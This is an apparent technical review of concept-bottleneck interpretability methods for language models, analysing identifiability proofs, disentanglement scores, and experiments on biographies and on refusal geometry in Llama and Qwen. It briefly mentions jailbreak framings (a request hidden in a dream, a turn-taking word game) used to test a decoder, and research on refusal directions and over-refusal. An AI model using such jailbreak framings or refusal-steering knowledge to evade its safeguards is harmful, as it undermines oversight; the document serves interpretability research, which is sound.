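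The log-linear assumption can still hold here. Suppose w is 1 if the request concerns weapons and 0 otherwise, and a is 1 if it asks for instructions and 0 otherwise. Log-odds of 4w + 4a − 6 then give an 88% chance of refusal when both concepts are present and 12% when only one is. Some pairs of prompts also differ in just one concept. But two classes form only one pair, which gives only one guess, and one guess can't span two dimensions.

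Finer behaviour classes can restore the assumption. Suppose the model adds a warning when it explains what a grenade is, but not when it explains how to bake bread. If these answers form separate classes, refusals differ from plain instructions only in the weapons concept, and from answers with a warning only in the request for instructions.

The refusal study has only three classes: low, medium and high refusal. Whether it meets the assumption depends on how often the model refuses harmful requests about innocuous topics. If the model nearly always refuses them, topic separates low from medium and harmfulness separates medium from high, which fits the researchers' interpretation of the two coordinates. If it refuses them about half the time, they fall into the medium class along with harmless requests on sensitive topics. Changing either concept can then move a prompt from low to medium,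 and the assumption fails for all three pairs of classes.

### Correlated concepts, and whether anyone can check

The concepts don't have to be independent, but the data must contain the right combinations of them, because an interchange intervention can create an example that no prompt matches. Suppose x_k is the bio of a female painter and the five samples come from the high-paid class. The chance that at least one sample shares her gender is 97% if half the people in that class are women, and 41% if a tenth are. If none are, every sample differs from her in both concepts, and an encoder can lower the loss by putting this combined difference into one coordinate.

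Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is hard to verify on real data, and in the refusal study they call it unverifiable. They suggest that the axis-aligned plot of refusals supports the assumption. This is weak evidence, because the contrastive loss trains the encoder to produce such a plot.

A researcher can partly test the assumption by editing prompts. They would change only the topic of a request in some edits and only its harmfulness in others, and measure the model's refusal probability each time. If both kinds of edit move prompts from the low class to the medium class, no single concept separates the two classes. This test works only for concepts the researcher can name. For the rest, they can repeat the comparison between random seeds from the width sweep, but allow only reordering and rescaling of the coordinates instead of any affine map.

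Tests with known concepts should also include several concepts that vary together. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) stresses the importance of such tests. One reason, as the painter example shows, is that a method can look successful on each concept separately and still confuse two that usually go together.

### Other ways to fix the axes

The proof of Theorem 2 adapts one from *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations* (Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio, 2022). There, the researcher observes real before-and-after pairs, such as pictures of balls on a table before and after someone moves one. Each type of change shifts the hidden variables by the same unknown amount in every scene. The encoder must reproduce a guessed shift for all scenes, so it cannot choose a convenient pair. If each change affects only one variable and the changes span all dimensions, the solution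 is unique up to order and scale, for any continuous distribution of the variables. This rules out the 37-degree rotation, because changing gender by 2 would move its output by (−1.2, 1.6) for every person, and no guess that shifts only one coordinate can match that.

Ahuja and colleagues also cover changes that affect several variables at once. If the blocks of variables that change together don't overlap, the variables within each block remain mixed, but a variable can be recovered by itself if it is the only one two blocks share. Using this approach on biographies would require editing each one so that one concept changes by a fixed amount. That is easy for gender, but the editor must already have thought of gender as a concept to edit.

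Lachapelle and colleagues use many prediction tasks instead of pairs. They assume that each task depends on only a few concepts, and penalise each task's readout for the number of coordinates it uses. A task that depends only on gender needs one coordinate if the encoder is aligned and two if it is rotated, so the penalty favours alignment. Their theorem requires that, for every concept, the tasks that don't depend on it together depend on all the others. With two concepts, at least one task must depend only on gender and another only on occupation. The theorem also assumes infinitely many tasks with varied weights.

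On computer-generated images of 3D shapes, the approach remained accurate when the hidden variables were strongly correlated, while a method based on independent component analysis, which assumes independence, became much less accurate. Asking a language model more questions about each bio could supply such tasks and can also raise r, but a single behaviour like refusal would not be enough.

The *sparse shift autoencoder* relies on pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts but not all. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame", which differ in three of five concepts. The autoencoder reconstructs the difference between the two texts' final-layer activations from as few concept changes as possible. Exact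 reconstruction alone determines these changes only up to a linear map. Keeping the changes few rules out maps that mix concepts, because mixing raises the average number of nonzero changes.

The guarantee requires that activations depend linearly on the concepts and that the sizes of the changes vary continuously. It also requires that, for any two concepts, each changes in at least one pair where the other stays fixed. This condition fails if two concepts always change together, but not if they are only correlated.

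On word pairs with two correlated concepts, the learned coordinates had a mean correlation of 0.90 with the true concepts, against 0.58 for the best ordinary sparse autoencoder. On refusal prompts, the advantage almost disappeared (0.62 against 0.61). The method needs no behaviour labels, so it finds whatever varies between the texts, including differences that don't affect refusals. Its decoder turns a concept change back into a change in the activation, which gives a direction for steering the model. Joshi and colleagues note that the method of Goyal and colleagues can't supply such directions because it has only an encoder.

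Zhou and Klindt don't need pairs or additional tasks, but they make strong assumptions about the concepts. Their Theorem 4.3 assumes that each concept is non-negative and exponentially distributed within a class, and that the concepts are independent given the class. The classes must be equally common and have equal entropy, and the width must equal the number of concepts. The encoder's outputs must also be non-negative, with a fixed average variance within classes, and training must produce the solution with the smallest average squared output, which they call its energy.

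Requiring non-negative outputs rules out the 37-degree rotation, because 0.8o − 0.6s is negative when s is large enough. It still allows mixtures with positive weights, such as o + s, but the energy penalty rules those out. When one coordinate combines two non-negative concepts, their averages are added before being squared, so the energy is higher than separate coordinates would need at the same variance.

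In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, moderate departures from equal entropy, conditional independence and the exponential shape did little harm, but allowing negative concept values substantially worsened alignment. Their theorem, like the proof by Reizinger and colleagues, assumes that the class generates the concepts rather than the reverse. Adding a ReLU and an energy penalty to the bottleneck would therefore not be enough to make their guarantee apply.

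## What has the method recovered in experiments?

The proofs don't guarantee aligned coordinates for continuous concepts or hard labels, so the case for the method depends heavily on experiments. Goyal and colleagues ran three sets, on artificial data, biographies and refusals. They knew the true concepts in the first two and could score ẑ against them, but they judged the refusal result from a plot because they didn't know the true concepts there.

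### How to score a recovered concept

Three of the four scores come from *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018). The procedure trains one regressor per concept to predict the concept's true value from ẑ, then records how important each coordinate is to each regressor. For a linear regressor on standardised data, a coordinate's importance is the absolute value of its weight.

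*Disentanglement* measures whether each coordinate is useful for only one concept. For each coordinate, the researcher converts its importances for the different concepts into shares that add up to one, and computes

disentanglement = 1 − entropy of the shares

The logarithm's base is the number of concepts, so the entropy lies between 0 and 1. The overall score is an average weighted by each coordinate's importance. *Completeness* applies the same formula to concepts instead of coordinates and equals 1 if each concept depends on a single coordinate. *Informativeness* measures how well the regressors predict the concepts from ẑ as a whole. Eastwood and Williams report it as an error, while Goyal and colleagues use a scale on which 1 is best.

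The fourth score is the *mean correlation coefficient*, or MCC. As *ICE-BeeM* (2020) describes it, the researcher correlates every coordinate with every concept, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation, and averages those correlations.

An example shows how far the scores can disagree. Suppose occupation level o and gender s are independent with equal variance, and an encoder outputs

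ẑ₁ = o + 0.5s and ẑ₂ = 0.5o + s

The best predictor of o is (4/3)ẑ₁ − (2/3)ẑ₂, which relies on ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ in shares of 2/3 and 1/3. Disentanglement and completeness are therefore both only 0.08. The MCC looks like a success at 0.89, and informativeness is perfect because the predictor is exact.

In two dimensions, MCC stays high even when the concepts are badly mixed. The 45-degree rotation, which spreads both concepts equally over both coordinates, still scores 0.71. The disentanglement score is much stricter. With two concepts, a coordinate with 90% of its importance on one concept scores only 0.53, and a score of 0.86 requires about 98%.

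MCC is even less reliable when concepts are correlated. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) prove in *Who Guards the Guardians?* that it can approach 1 for a mixed encoder as the correlation between concepts grows. In the example above, raising the correlation between o and s from 0 to 0.9 lifts the MCC from 0.89 to 0.99 without any change to the encoder. Dhanya Sridhar co-wrote both this paper and the one that introduced the bottleneck method. Joshi and colleagues also found that disentanglement falls close to zero under any substantial mixing, even if ẑ keeps all the information. A disentanglement score near zero therefore means that the axes are wrong, and informativeness is needed to tell whether ẑ contains the concepts at all.

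Disentanglement scores also depend on the choice of regressor. Eastwood and Williams gave the same image representation a score of 0.66 with linear regressors and 0.90 with random forests. Goyal and colleagues don't name their regressor, so it's safer to compare scores within their tables than with those in other papers.

### Artificial data

Goyal and colleagues compared the full method with two baselines. The first, *autoencoding*, trains the bottleneck to reconstruct its input from ẑ without behaviour labels. The second adds the prediction loss to the reconstruction loss. The full method combines the prediction loss with the contrastive loss, and its published objective has no reconstruction term.

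For the artificial data, the researchers drew 20,000 samples of two or three concepts from normal distributions. They assigned behaviour classes so that every concept separated some pair of classes. With two concepts, the classes followed the pattern of the income example.

They then turned the concepts into a longer vector x in three ways. Linear mixing produced entries such as z₁ + z₂ and 3z₁ − 2z₂. In the sparse non-linear version, each entry depended on one concept, as in 6 sin(z₁). The non-sparse non-linear version included products such as z₁²z₂. They trained a variational autoencoder on x and used it instead of a language model to compute g(x).

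| Concepts and mixing | Disentanglement: autoencoding | + prediction | Full method | MCC: autoencoding | + prediction | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, linear | 0.30 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 2, non-linear, sparse | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| 2, non-linear, non-sparse | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 3, linear | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
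| 3, non-linear, sparse | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 3, non-linear, non-sparse | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

The full method had the highest disentanglement and MCC in every row. Its MCC ranged from 0.89 to 0.99, compared with 0.60 to 0.86 for the baselines. Adding prediction to reconstruction raised disentanglement in three rows and lowered it in the other three, roughly as expected if the prediction loss does not favor any axes over others.

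The autoencoding baseline was unlikely to do well here. Eastwood and Williams warn that if concepts have a spherically symmetric distribution and mix linearly, the data determine them only up to a rotation. Disentanglement then depends on which rotation training produces. Independent normal concepts with equal variance have this symmetry, so low scores for reconstruction alone are weak evidence for any competing method.

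The proof of Theorem 2 does not cover continuous concepts, yet the full method's encoders came out close to aligned. Goyal and colleagues report results for only one number of candidates in the contrastive loss, so it is unclear whether that number explains the near-alignment.

These tests can't show whether the bottleneck filters out irrelevant information, because x contains only the concepts. Two or three numbers describe x completely, so informativeness was 1.0 in every case but one, including for the baseline trained without behaviour labels.

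Some of the mixing functions are also easier to undo than their names suggest. The two-concept, non-sparse vector includes the entries z₁ + 3z₂ and 2z₁ + z₂, from which a weighted sum recovers z₁ exactly:

z₁ = [3(2z₁ + z₂) − (z₁ + 3z₂)] / 5

The three-concept version has no such shortcut. The full method's lead in MCC was smaller there (0.89 against 0.86), but its lead in disentanglement was still large (0.89 against 0.54).

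### Biographies with simulated labels

Biographies are a harder test because they contain a lot of information unrelated to gender or occupation level. The occupation levels also group people whose biographies have little in common. For example, doctors' and lawyers' biographies use different vocabularies, but the encoder has to place them together because they have the same label. Goyal and colleagues chose this grouping to check that the method could find a concept at the right level of abstraction rather than the most obvious distinction in the text.

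| Model | Method | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Autoencoding | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| | + prediction | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| | Full method | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Qwen-7B | Autoencoding | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| | + prediction | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| | Full method | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
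| Llama-3.1-8B | Autoencoding | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| | + prediction | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| | Full method | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

On Llama, adding the prediction loss raised informativeness from 0.49 to 0.84 but left disentanglement at 0.05. Reconstruction alone failed because two numbers can't describe a whole biography, and the features that help most with reconstruction need not include gender or pay. The prediction loss trained the encoder to keep information that predicts the behaviour labels, but the encoder still mixed the two concepts. Adding the contrastive loss separated them, raising disentanglement to 0.86. DistilBERT and Qwen show the same pattern.

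The full method also raised informativeness from 0.84 to 0.98 on Llama. Aligning the axes can't explain this gain if the earlier ẑ was only a rotation of the correct one, because a flexible enough regressor can undo a rotation.

The numbers make sense if informativeness is an average of classification accuracies, which Goyal and colleagues don't confirm. If the six combinations of gender and occupation level were equally common, guessing would get gender right 50% of the time and occupation level 33%, for an average of 42%. Under the same assumption, an encoder that revealed only the behaviour class would give the occupation level of every bio, but gender only for medium-paid people. With guesses for everyone else, gender accuracy would be 67%, and the average over both concepts would be 83%.

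The prediction baseline scored 0.83 to 0.85 on all three models, very close to that figure, so it may have learned the four classes and little else. An average of 0.97 to 0.99 is possible only if ẑ also encodes the gender of nearly all doctors and painters, whose classes don't depend on gender. That would fit the researchers' aim of recovering the concepts and not merely the class. A gender signal learned from accountants' bios could easily carry over to doctors' bios, because "she" means the same in both.

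It's less clear which change produced this improvement. Moving from the second baseline to the full method adds the contrastive loss and, going by the published objective, also removes reconstruction. Reconstruction uses the same two numbers, so removing it could by itself leave more room for gender. A baseline with only the prediction loss would separate the two effects, but Goyal and colleagues don't report one. The rise in disentanglement is easier to attribute to the contrastive loss, because the prediction loss is the same for every rotation of the axes.

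The full method's MCC is lower than its disentanglement would suggest, likely in part because MCC measures linear correlation. If an encoder places low, medium and high occupation levels at −1, 0 and 5, a tree-based regressor can still predict the level perfectly from that coordinate, but the correlation with evenly spaced levels falls to 0.93. Spread within each level lowers it further. Hard labels leave this spacing largely undetermined, so the order of the levels in ẑ is more reliable for an auditor than the distances between them.

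### How far the biography result can be trusted

The rule that assigned the behaviour classes satisfies the method's main assumption by design, so the experiment tests only whether training can find the concepts when that assumption holds. Goyal and colleagues report no run in which the assumption fails, for example because a behaviour requires two concepts at once. Such a run would show whether the method produces an obviously poor result or a neat plot whose axes don't match the concepts.

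A bigger problem is that they chose the encoder using concept labels, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary. They tried 16 encoder sizes and kept the one with the highest disentanglement on the validation set, a score that requires those labels.

Such a search could matter even if training had no preference for the true axes. In a simple model where each of the 16 encoders has a random rotation, the best one would typically lie within two or three degrees of an axis and score between 0.7 and 0.8 for disentanglement with linear regressors. The reported scores of 0.80 to 0.91 are only moderately higher.

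Two facts suggest that selection doesn't fully explain the alignment. On the artificial data, the encoders had a fixed size and the researchers selected checkpoints by validation loss, yet alignment was at least as good. The prediction baseline also scored only 0.05 to 0.18 on the biographies. Random rotations should have given it much higher scores if it went through the same search, but Goyal and colleagues don't state whether it did. The contrastive loss probably accounts for most of the alignment, but the biography scores show what the method can achieve when someone who knows the answers picks the encoder. The average over all 16 encoders, or the score of one chosen by the contrastive loss alone, would better indicate what an auditor could expect.

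The significance tests don't measure how much the result changes when training starts from different random weights either. That variation matters most here because the method's difficulty lies in choosing between equally predictive solutions. The researchers divided each test set into five parts, scored each part and compared methods with t-tests. For the biographies, this gives five groups of about 600 people, all scored with the same trained encoder. The tests therefore show only that the difference isn't an accident of which biographies were in the test set.

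BiasBios may be too easy a test. SHIFT, a technique for removing an unwanted concept such as gender from a classifier, normally uses sparse autoencoder features. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that these features weren't needed on this dataset and concludes that simple datasets like it are poor tests of such methods. If a few words such as "he" and "she" reveal gender, separating it from occupation is much easier than separating, say, the harmfulness of a request from its subject.

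### Refusals in Llama and Qwen

The refusal study uses a bottleneck of width two and takes its three classes from a language model's own refusal probabilities. Its prompts came from three sets of 500, labelled harmful, harmless and pseudo-harmful (Goyal and colleagues' term for prompts that merely sound harmful). Training did not use these labels. The researchers used them afterwards to colour the plotted points and see what the axes meant.

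With reconstruction alone, the harmful, pseudo-harmful and harmless prompts overlapped in Llama's plot. Adding prediction separated them into three clusters, but neighbouring clusters differed along both axes. With the full method, harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts differed mainly along the first axis, while pseudo-harmful and harmless prompts differed mainly along the second. The researchers interpret the first axis as harmfulness and the second as topic. They describe the same arrangement for Qwen-7B.

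The study presents the plots as evidence that the method works on natural data, and describes the neat separation of the prompt sets as notable because the labels record only refusal probability. The separation is less impressive the more closely the prompt sets match the refusal classes. If Llama refuses nearly all harmful prompts, about half of the pseudo-harmful ones and almost no harmless ones, the three classes are nearly the same as the three sets, and any good classifier would separate them. The study reports no table of prompt sets against refusal classes and no classification accuracy on held-out prompts, so the plots are the only result.

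The claim that the second axis represents topic is the weakest, because a single scale of refusal probability, bent in the middle, would also produce an L shape.

A fourth set of prompts could distinguish the two explanations. It would contain harmful requests about innocent-sounding subjects, such as how to frighten an elderly neighbour into moving out. If the axes are harmfulness and topic, these prompts should fall in the empty corner of the plot, where harmfulness matches the harmful set and topic matches the harmless set. If the encoder has split one scale, no prompt can land there, and the new ones will fall along the existing L shape.

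The encoder size carried over from the biographies may not suit refusals either, because the refusal training set is much smaller. The agreement between Llama and Qwen is somewhat reassuring, but both plots use the same prompts, number of classes and width, so any artefact of those choices would appear in both.

### How many dimensions does refusal have?

Other research on refusal can help us judge whether two is a plausible number. The best-known early result is from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which computed the difference between a chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. It found that changing activations along the direction of this difference was enough to control whether the model refused.

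Later work found more directions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a search for *cones*, which are sets of directions built by adding a few perpendicular basis directions with non-negative weights. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, and sampled 256 directions from each cone to check that they influenced refusal.

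The researchers treat every direction in a cone as corresponding to the same concept, refusal itself, so this result doesn't mean that refusal depends on five concepts. A model can respond in the same way to pushes in many different directions. The number of directions that control a behaviour is therefore a different quantity from the number of concepts that determine it. The effective dimension r is a third quantity, because it depends on how the researcher defines the behaviour classes.

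Zhao and colleagues' findings offer better support for the harmfulness axis than for the other axis. They found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and according to *Minionese*, interventions showed that these play different roles in the model. This makes a harmfulness coordinate plausible. But their second direction represents the decision to refuse, whereas Goyal and colleagues interpret their own second axis as the topic of the request.

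The most useful comparison is *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, by Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026). They collected prompts for 11 kinds of refusal or non-compliance, ranging from hate speech to questions with missing information, and computed a direction for each. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to directions for incomplete or unsupported requests.

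The researchers then added each of the 11 directions to the model's activations with increasing strength. All 11 had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and benign prompts. They differed mostly in the kind of refusal they produced, such as citing a policy or asking for missing context. A second intervention showed that the safety direction didn't fully account for refusals of incomplete or unsupported requests, so the single control doesn't completely describe the model's refusals.

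Goyal and colleagues created their three refusal classes by clustering refusal probabilities, which measure whether the model refuses but not how. If refusals differ mostly in how the model refuses, these classes omit most of the variation. Classes based on the kind of refusal would preserve it and could support a bottleneck width of two or more. The results of Joad and colleagues therefore make it more likely both that refusal has several dimensions inside the model and that the three-class label captures only one of them.

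The pseudo-harmful prompts may need more than one coordinate. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) compared activations from mistaken refusals of harmless prompts with those from refusals of harmful ones. The activations from mistaken refusals needed substantially more principal components to account for 80% of the variance. Some of that spread may reflect more varied subjects, since a principal component needn't affect refusal. Still, a single "topic" value is a crude summary if harmless prompts can trigger refusals for many different reasons.

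The more recent *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) examines Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of the model in the refusal study. It describes subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions, built from 200 pairs of refusing and complying answers. Even five dimensions did not fully capture refusals in general contexts, as opposed to refusals triggered by safety training. The number of dimensions needed therefore depends on which refusals a study includes, and Goyal and colleagues included only those that bear on safety.

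The number of dimensions that refusal occupies in a model also depends on how developers trained the model. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) studied a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and linked its low-dimensional refusals to training examples that begin with the same few phrases. More varied openings were associated with a less concentrated structure. Goyal and colleagues identified refusals by such common openings, so their measure will fit some models better than others. A bottleneck width that suits Llama-3.1-8B also may not suit a model with more varied refusals.

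No one seems to have replicated these experiments, and there are no known tests of the method on newer models. The study's three language models date from 2019 (DistilBERT), 2023 (Qwen-7B) and 2024 (Llama-3.1-8B). Research on refusal has since moved on to reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) reports multi-dimensional refusal subspaces in Qwen 3 models of this type. Applying the bottleneck to reasoning models would require choosing a new token position, because whether the model will refuse may not yet be determined at the end of the prompt.

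## How does a narrow layer compare with sparse or labelled concept layers?

Researchers can keep a concept layer readable by giving it few dimensions, as Goyal and colleagues do, by giving it thousands of features but allowing only a few to be active on any input, or by training each entry to match a named concept. The choice determines which labels the layer needs, how much work the person reading it has to do, and which errors are likely. The auditor from the income example, who hasn't thought of gender, is a useful test case for all three designs.

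### Few dimensions

For that auditor, a bottleneck of width two needs only behaviour labels and can reveal gender even if no one listed it as a concept. But a question about creditworthiness needs new labels and a new encoder, and the old coordinates may not carry over. The layer can also fail without warning, by producing two axes that look clean but mix concepts.

### Few active features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels at all. It takes an activation g(x) with D entries and computes a vector f of m features, where m is usually several times D. A second map then rebuilds the activation from the features. In one common version:

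f = TopK(W g(x) + b)

ĝ = V f + c

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so the SAE's output ĝ is a weighted sum of k columns of V, plus a constant. Training makes ĝ as close as possible to the activation g(x). Researchers treat each column as the direction of one concept and interpret it by looking at the texts on which its feature is most active.

Sparsity limits how many features a person has to read for one input, but a sparse layer can carry far more information than a narrow one. There are about 2¹⁹⁶ ways to choose 16 active features out of 32,768, so the choice alone can carry 196 bits, before counting how active each feature is. A narrow layer of two 32-bit numbers can carry 64 bits. The extra capacity suits an SAE, which has to describe the whole activation, not just the part that affects one behaviour. Its features probably include gender, but also the person's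 hobbies and university, so the auditor has to find out which ones affect the salary answer.

### The comparison on biographies

Goyal and colleagues compared their bottleneck with LlamaScope, a public collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. They used the 64 that read the residual stream, two for each of the model's 32 layers, with about 32,000 and 128,000 features. They then scored the features against the true gender and occupation level of each biography. The SAEs with 32,000 features gave these results:

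| Representation | Disentanglement, average over layers | Disentanglement, best layer | Informativeness, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Two features most predictive of the behaviour class | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Enough predictive features for an informativeness of 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.46 | at least 0.95 |
| Best single feature for each true concept | – | 0.76 | 0.62 |
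| Bottleneck of width two (final layer only) | – | 0.86 | 0.98 |

Together, the SAE features hold nearly all the information about both concepts, but it is difficult to pick out a few that are useful on their own. Keeping only two features matches the bottleneck's width, but the two that best predict the behaviour class were close to useless at most layers. The researchers also used the true concept labels to pick the best feature for gender and the best for occupation level. This raised disentanglement to 0.76 at the best layer, but informativeness was still only 0.62. With 128,000 features, the corresponding maximum was 0.73.

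Goyal and colleagues suspect that SAE features are more specific than the concepts. They cite work in which an SAE could split "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Occupation level could easily be split in the same way. In the earlier example of 12 equally common occupations, four in each level, a feature active only for doctors would raise accuracy on occupation level from 33% to only 42%. Identifying the level of every biography would take eight such features, one for each high-level and medium-level occupation.

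The low disentanglement may partly reflect correlations in the data. If most of the nurses are women, a feature that is active only for nurses also helps predict gender, which may lower its disentanglement score even though it represents a single concept.

The comparison is uneven, as Goyal and colleagues acknowledge, because only the bottleneck learned from the behaviour labels. The SAEs learned to reconstruct activations, and nothing in that task favours one feature for well-paid occupations over separate features for doctors and lawyers. The bottleneck's encoder can also combine thousands of activation entries into one coordinate, while the last SAE test allows only one existing feature per concept. The researchers also used concept labels to choose the encoder's size. Some of their other choices favoured the SAEs, such as reporting the best of 32 layers, but these do little to offset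 the difference in training.

The result is still useful to an auditor who has a public SAE, because it suggests that two of the SAE's features won't replace a layer trained on the question. It doesn't show that narrowness works better than sparsity.

### Sparse features trained on the model's answers

ClassifSAE is more similar to the bottleneck. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE together with a classifier. They used one activation per sentence, in most models from the token just before the predicted label. The SAE rebuilds this activation from all its features, while the classifier must reproduce the language model's own answer from a small reserved group of them. Training therefore pushes the features that matter for the answer into the reserved group. Like the bottleneck, this method needs behaviour labels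 but no concept labels. Another loss term discourages any feature from being active on more than 10% of sentences.

Le Bail and colleagues extracted 20 concepts from each of seven language models on four tasks, such as sorting news by topic and detecting offensive tweets. They compared ClassifSAE with a plain SAE trained on the same data and with HI-Concept, a method that explicitly rewards concepts for affecting the model's predictions. The averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest model, were:

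| | Plain SAE | HI-Concept | ClassifSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions that stay the same when the rebuilt activation replaces the original | 88.9% | 98.3% | 96.4% |
| Predictions that change when one active concept is removed | 16.0% | 7.3% | 17.6% |
| Similarity of the sentences that activate a concept (standardised) | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Sentences that activate a typical concept | 41.9% | 61.3% | 10.1% |

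Sentences that shared a ClassifSAE concept were more alike than those that shared a plain SAE concept in all seven models. Removing a ClassifSAE concept also changed more predictions than removing a plain SAE concept in six of the seven. Training on behaviour therefore improves sparse features, so the biography comparison probably understates what a sparse layer can do. HI-Concept's concepts affected predictions more than ClassifSAE's in every model except one, but the sentences that shared them had much less in common.

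These tests had no true concepts to score against, so their results can't be compared with the bottleneck's 0.86. Training ClassifSAE on the four biography classes would give a direct comparison, but the 10% limit on how often a feature is active would have to change first. If half the biographies describe women, a single "woman" feature would be active five times as often as the limit allows, and the loss would favour splitting it into at least five narrower features.

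### A sparse layer for many questions

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses sparsity to build one layer that can be used to answer many questions about a model's behaviour. The encoder takes the activations at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and, for each token, keeps the 16 strongest of 32,768 concepts. The decoder is a copy of the same language model with a small set of extra trainable weights. It receives the active concepts and a question in plain English, such as whether the assistant is assuming a particular gender for the user, and writes an answer. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so the concepts it keeps can't depend on what is asked.

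Training begins with unlabelled web text cut into passages of 48 tokens. The language model reads the first 32 tokens, the encoder compresses the activations of tokens 17 to 32, and the decoder predicts the last 16. After 72 million tokens, Huang and colleagues froze the encoder and trained the decoder on questions about 78 attributes of users, such as employment and marital status. They held back gender and age for testing.

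Once the first stage of training had reached 36 million tokens, the decoder did about as well on those two attributes as LatentQA, a similar system that reads the activations with no bottleneck. Replacing the encoder with an ordinary SAE gave poor results. As with ClassifSAE, concepts trained to predict behaviour were better at predicting it.

The bottleneck did more harm on some harder tasks. Huang and colleagues tested whether the decoder could recognise a harmful request inside a jailbreak. The decoder recognised the request 50% of the time when the jailbreak presented it as part of a dream, compared with less than 30% for the other methods. But on a jailbreak in which three characters take turns to say one word each, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success. Sixteen concepts per token had evidently left out some of the information in the activations.

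The concepts are also not clearly easier to interpret than those of an SAE. They scored better with little training data, but SAEs with 50 active features overtook them as the data grew. When the researchers planted a known concept in the activations, the SAE found more features relevant to it. The researchers conclude that standard SAEs may still be the best dictionary for studying a model's activations.

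In one of their case studies, Llama refuses harmful requests and usually gives the user's safety as the reason. When asked whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability in about half of its answers. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that included legal contexts. That description also includes full stops and references to future events, so the concept may be active on many harmless prompts too, and its rate on those is needed for comparison. Still, the system can suggest an explanation in words, whereas a person has to interpret each axis in Goyal and colleagues' plot of refusals.

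The income auditor would get a list of small clues. In an example where the assistant took the user to be male, the relevant concepts included the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A person or the decoder still has to connect these concepts to gender.

### Named concepts

The concepts in a labelled layer have names from the start, but a person or a machine has to choose them. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) adapts the image classifiers of Koh and colleagues to text. Koh's team resized an existing layer to match the number of concepts. Tan and colleagues argue that this would damage a language model's representation, which has far more entries than there are concepts, so they keep it at full size and add a linear projection from it to the concepts. The final prediction still depends only on the concepts, but the bottleneck now comes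 after the representation, as in the layer of Goyal and colleagues.

For film reviews, people labelled four concepts (acting, storyline, emotional arousal and cinematography) as positive, negative or unknown. With human labels alone, the concept layer reduced the accuracy of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, from 84.1% to 82.3% on film reviews and from 71.4% to 71.0% on restaurant reviews. BERT's accuracy fell by 3.1 and 1.5 percentage points respectively.

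Tan and colleagues also had ChatGPT propose further concepts, such as the soundtrack, and label reviews with them. On the enlarged restaurant data, BERT scored 71.8% without a concept layer and 68.2% with one that used ChatGPT's labels uncritically. Blending human-labelled examples with ChatGPT-labelled ones raised the concept layer's score to 70.6%.

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) automated the whole process in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. ChatGPT proposes a list of concepts for each class, and a separate model scores how similar each text is to each concept. The concept layer learns to reproduce these scores, and a linear readout predicts the class from the layer's output. The table gives the accuracy of a RoBERTa model with and without this layer.

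| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | No concept layer | Original scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 2 | 208 | 94.6% | 90.1% | 94.1% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 2 | 248 | 97.8% | 93.1% | 98.1% |
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 216 | 95.1% | 90.1% | 94.5% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 14 | 476 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 99.3% |

The correction accounts for most of the recovery, and it uses the class labels. It sets a concept's score to zero if ChatGPT proposed the concept for one class and the text belongs to another. Sun and colleagues discuss a negative Yelp review that praises the lobster tails but complains about the price. If "amazing flavors" came from the list for positive reviews, its corrected score for this review would be zero, even though the reviewer liked the food.

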